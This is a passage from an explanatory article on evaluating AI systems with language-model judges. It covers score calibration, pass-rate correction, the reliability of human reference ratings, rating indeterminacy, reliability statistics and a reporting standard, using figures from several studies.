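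The converted scores were also unsuitable for a pass mark. When Lyu and Thompson counted converted scores of 7 or more as passes, the acceptance rate was still wrong by a median of 10.7 percentage points, and by 39.6 for the worst judge. In the invented example, only the last group has a converted score above 7, so 200 of the 500 responses pass, or 40%. But people gave 7 or more to 286 responses, or 57%. Many of the responses converted to 6.7 were ones that people passed, but the whole group now fails. This happens because converting scores to means moves them towards the middle, and when the middle is close to the pass mark, a small shift can move whole groups across it.

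The developer can fix this by calibrating the quantity that the decision uses. The developer records whether each human rating was 7 or higher, applies the same four steps to those pass/fail results, and averages the converted chances. In the example, the average is 57%. Averaging matters because counting every response with a chance above one half as a pass would give 80%. On the survey data, this method's error was at most 0.1 points for every judge.

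That near-perfect figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lyu and Thompson got equally small errors by ignoring the judge and using the acceptance rate from the other four groups of tasks. A calibrated judge can report the right overall rate because that rate came from the human ratings used to calibrate it. A better test is whether the judge makes estimates from a limited number of human ratings more precise, and here it barely did. With an R² of 0.085, even an ideal linear correction would reduce the standard error by about 4%, roughly what 9% more human ratings would achieve.

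### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often want to reuse human labels from one assistant to correct the judge's pass rate for the next. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula:

true pass rate = (q − f) / (s − f)

where q is the share of responses that the judge accepts, s is the share of good responses that it accepts and f is the share of bad ones that it accepts. Suppose 90% of an assistant's responses are good, and the judge accepts 98% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. It then accepts 96.2% of all responses. The formula gives (0.962 − 0.80) / (0.98 − 0.80) = 0.90, as it should.

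This judge agrees with people on 90% of responses but accepts four in five bad ones. The small denominator, 0.18, magnifies every error in s and f. If the developer estimated them from 500 labelled responses, 450 good and 50 bad, the corrected pass rate would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, however many responses the judge then scored. Labelling 500 responses from the new assistant and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of 1.3 points. If the judge accepted only 5% of bad responses, the correction would add an error of about 0.7 points.

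The formula also assumes that s and f are the same for both assistants. This assumption fails if, say, the new assistant's mistakes are harder to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model compared, and says that using one calibration for all of them needs justification.

### Limits of the human reference

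Every check so far uses the human ratings as the target, so faults in those ratings limit the conclusions. In Lyu and Thompson's data, each response has only one human rating, so when a worker gives a 9 and the judge gives a 5, we can't tell which score is wrong. Random differences between workers therefore account for an unknown part of the 91.5% of variance that the best judge left unexplained.

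Random differences average out, so they would not produce a mean bias of −3.23. Shared leniency among the workers would, and the study can't rule out that Opus noticed faults they missed. The 61.1% is the share of ratings at 7 or above, which can differ from the share of responses that most workers would accept. If every response had a 61% chance of passing with any one worker, a majority vote of a large panel would pass nearly all of them.

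The occupation means are especially unreliable. Lyu and Thompson split the workers in each occupation into two random halves, and the two sets of means correlated at only 0.049. Adjusting for the full number of workers gives a reliability of 0.093. Under the usual assumptions, even a measure of the occupations' true scores would correlate with these means at no more than √0.093, or about 0.30. The fine-tuned Qwen's 0.254 is close to this limit, so the occupation verdicts reflect the shortage of data as much as the judges' quality. The median occupation had only two different tasks.

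Several ratings per response would help, but pooling them can make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three software engineering benchmarks. On one of them, six people rated descriptions of code changes from 0 to 4, and their ratings differed by 2 points or more on nearly half the items. On such contested items, a judge can seem to outperform people, partly because studies compare the judge with the median of several people but compare people with each other using single ratings, which are less steady. Selection also contributes, since an item counts as contested because those particular people disagreed on it, so their agreement is bound to be low. The paper compared each person with the median of the others, and also put a person in the judge's place. On contested code summaries, that person showed the same apparent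 advantage as GPT-4-turbo. Across all items, the best judge on each benchmark fell below the human baseline.

### When several ratings are defensible

Sometimes a rater thinks more than one rating is reasonable. For example, a comment may be toxic if the speaker meant it seriously and harmless if it was a joke. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most surveys hide it by making raters choose a single answer.

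Suppose 40 of 100 raters mark a comment "toxic" and 60 mark it "not toxic". All 100 may have been sure of their answer, or the 60 may have thought either answer was reasonable and picked the milder one. A moderator who wants to remove anything that most people could reasonably call toxic would keep the comment in the first case and delete it in the second, but the forced choices are the same in both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can reveal the underlying views only if the instructions provide an option for every such case, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when both answers are reasonable.

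Forced choices can distort judge selection because judges and people may resolve the same doubt differently. A judge that shares people's views but leans towards "toxic" when forced to choose will show poor agreement, while one with different views may match their choices by luck. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, selecting a judge by forced-choice agreement gave results up to 31% worse than selecting it by the full set of ratings each rater considered reasonable.

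The 31% is a worst case and depends partly on an assumption. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated which other ratings those people would have accepted. They varied how often someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had measured in the judges. When this was rare, comparing the full distributions of forced choices did nearly as well as their own method.

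This advice takes little work to follow. On a 1-to-10 scale with a pass mark of 7, doubt matters when a rater is choosing between 6 and 7, and the rubric can specify which score to give when both seem fair. A developer who already has forced-choice ratings can ask raters to mark every reasonable answer on about 100 items, which recovered most of the benefit in the experiments.

### Reliability statistics that describe the responses

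Some reliability statistics don't require human ratings, which are expensive. Zhu tested three from classical test theory, the branch of psychology that studies exams. Zhu constructed answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts, and decided which facts went into each answer, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers, and 180 of its outputs were usable. The table compares each statistic's value for the judge's verdicts with its value for the correct verdicts, using a pass mark of five facts where a statistic needs one.

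| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 (whether checklist items rise and fall together) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Share of pass/fail decisions that are right | 0.93 | 1.00 |

A perfect judge would score slightly worse than Haiku on two of the first three statistics and no better on the third. Each statistic was designed to answer a different question. KR-20 rises when some answers contain most of the facts and others contain few. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, it ranged from 0.01 for answers of equal quality to 0.68 for very unequal ones. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark, so it isn't a probability of being right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is about whether an answer would still pass with a different sample of facts on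 the checklist.

The match on KR-20 is partly a coincidence. The judge's errors clustered within certain answers, which raised the coefficient. Errors scattered across the answers at the same rate would have given about 0.47. But the general argument doesn't depend on the match. With one judge and one prompt, no formula can separate the judge's errors from differences between the answers, because the data contain no variation that comes from the judge alone.

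Zhu applies the same criticism to Choi and colleagues' marginal reliability, which would be lower for the same judge on a set of similar responses. Marginal reliability can still be used to compare judges on the same responses, but not to certify a judge in general. Comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones gave a more useful description of the judge. Haiku marked 10.4% of the missing facts as present and 0.1% of the present facts as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the developer would know which lines to rewrite.

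### What to disclose

Lyu and Thompson end with a reporting standard. The table adapts that standard and fills it in with their figures for GPT-OSS, the judge that looked best on mean bias.

| What to report | GPT-OSS in the survey of workers |
|---|---|
| The decision and the pass mark | Share of responses acceptable without edits, 7 or more out of 9 |
| The judge, its settings and what it saw | GPT-OSS-120B at temperature zero, one response per prompt, as part of a 35-field questionnaire |
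| The human reference | 4,501 ratings, one per response; reliability of occupation means 0.09 |
| Ranking, with ties | Pair accuracy 0.545; ordered 53% of pairs |
| Level and spread | Mean bias +0.12 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.22); spread 0.83 times the workers' |
| Pass rate | 78.4%, against 61.1% for workers |
| Averages or group verdicts | Disagreed with the workers' majority in 30.9% of occupations |
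| A simple rival | Word frequencies reach pair accuracy 0.643; calling every occupation acceptable gives 31.3% disagreement |

Some further items depend on how the developer used the judge:

- For a gate, give the share of bad responses accepted and of good ones rejected, overall and for each checklist line.
- For calibrated or corrected scores, state the method, the number of human labels, and whether they came from the same assistant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also asks what each confidence interval covers, since an interval for the sample of responses may leave out the error from calibration or from rerunning the judge.
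- Next to any reliability coefficient, give the number and spread of the responses and, where correct labels exist, the value that those labels would produce.
- Explain how the final number was computed and why in that way, as *LLJ Cards* requests, and publish the individual scores or at least their full distribution. Add the date of access, because a hosted judge can change.
- Say how the responses for human checking were chosen. A random sample is safer than one of cases that people find difficult. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, the ratings that were hardest to predict for human raters and for language models hardly coincided, with a rank correlation of 0.09.
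- If the developer tried several judges or prompts, report the chosen one's results on human ratings that played no part in the choice. Lyu and Thompson had inspected their test data repeatedly, so they label those results exploratory and reserve the stronger claim for the one finding that they confirmed on separate data.
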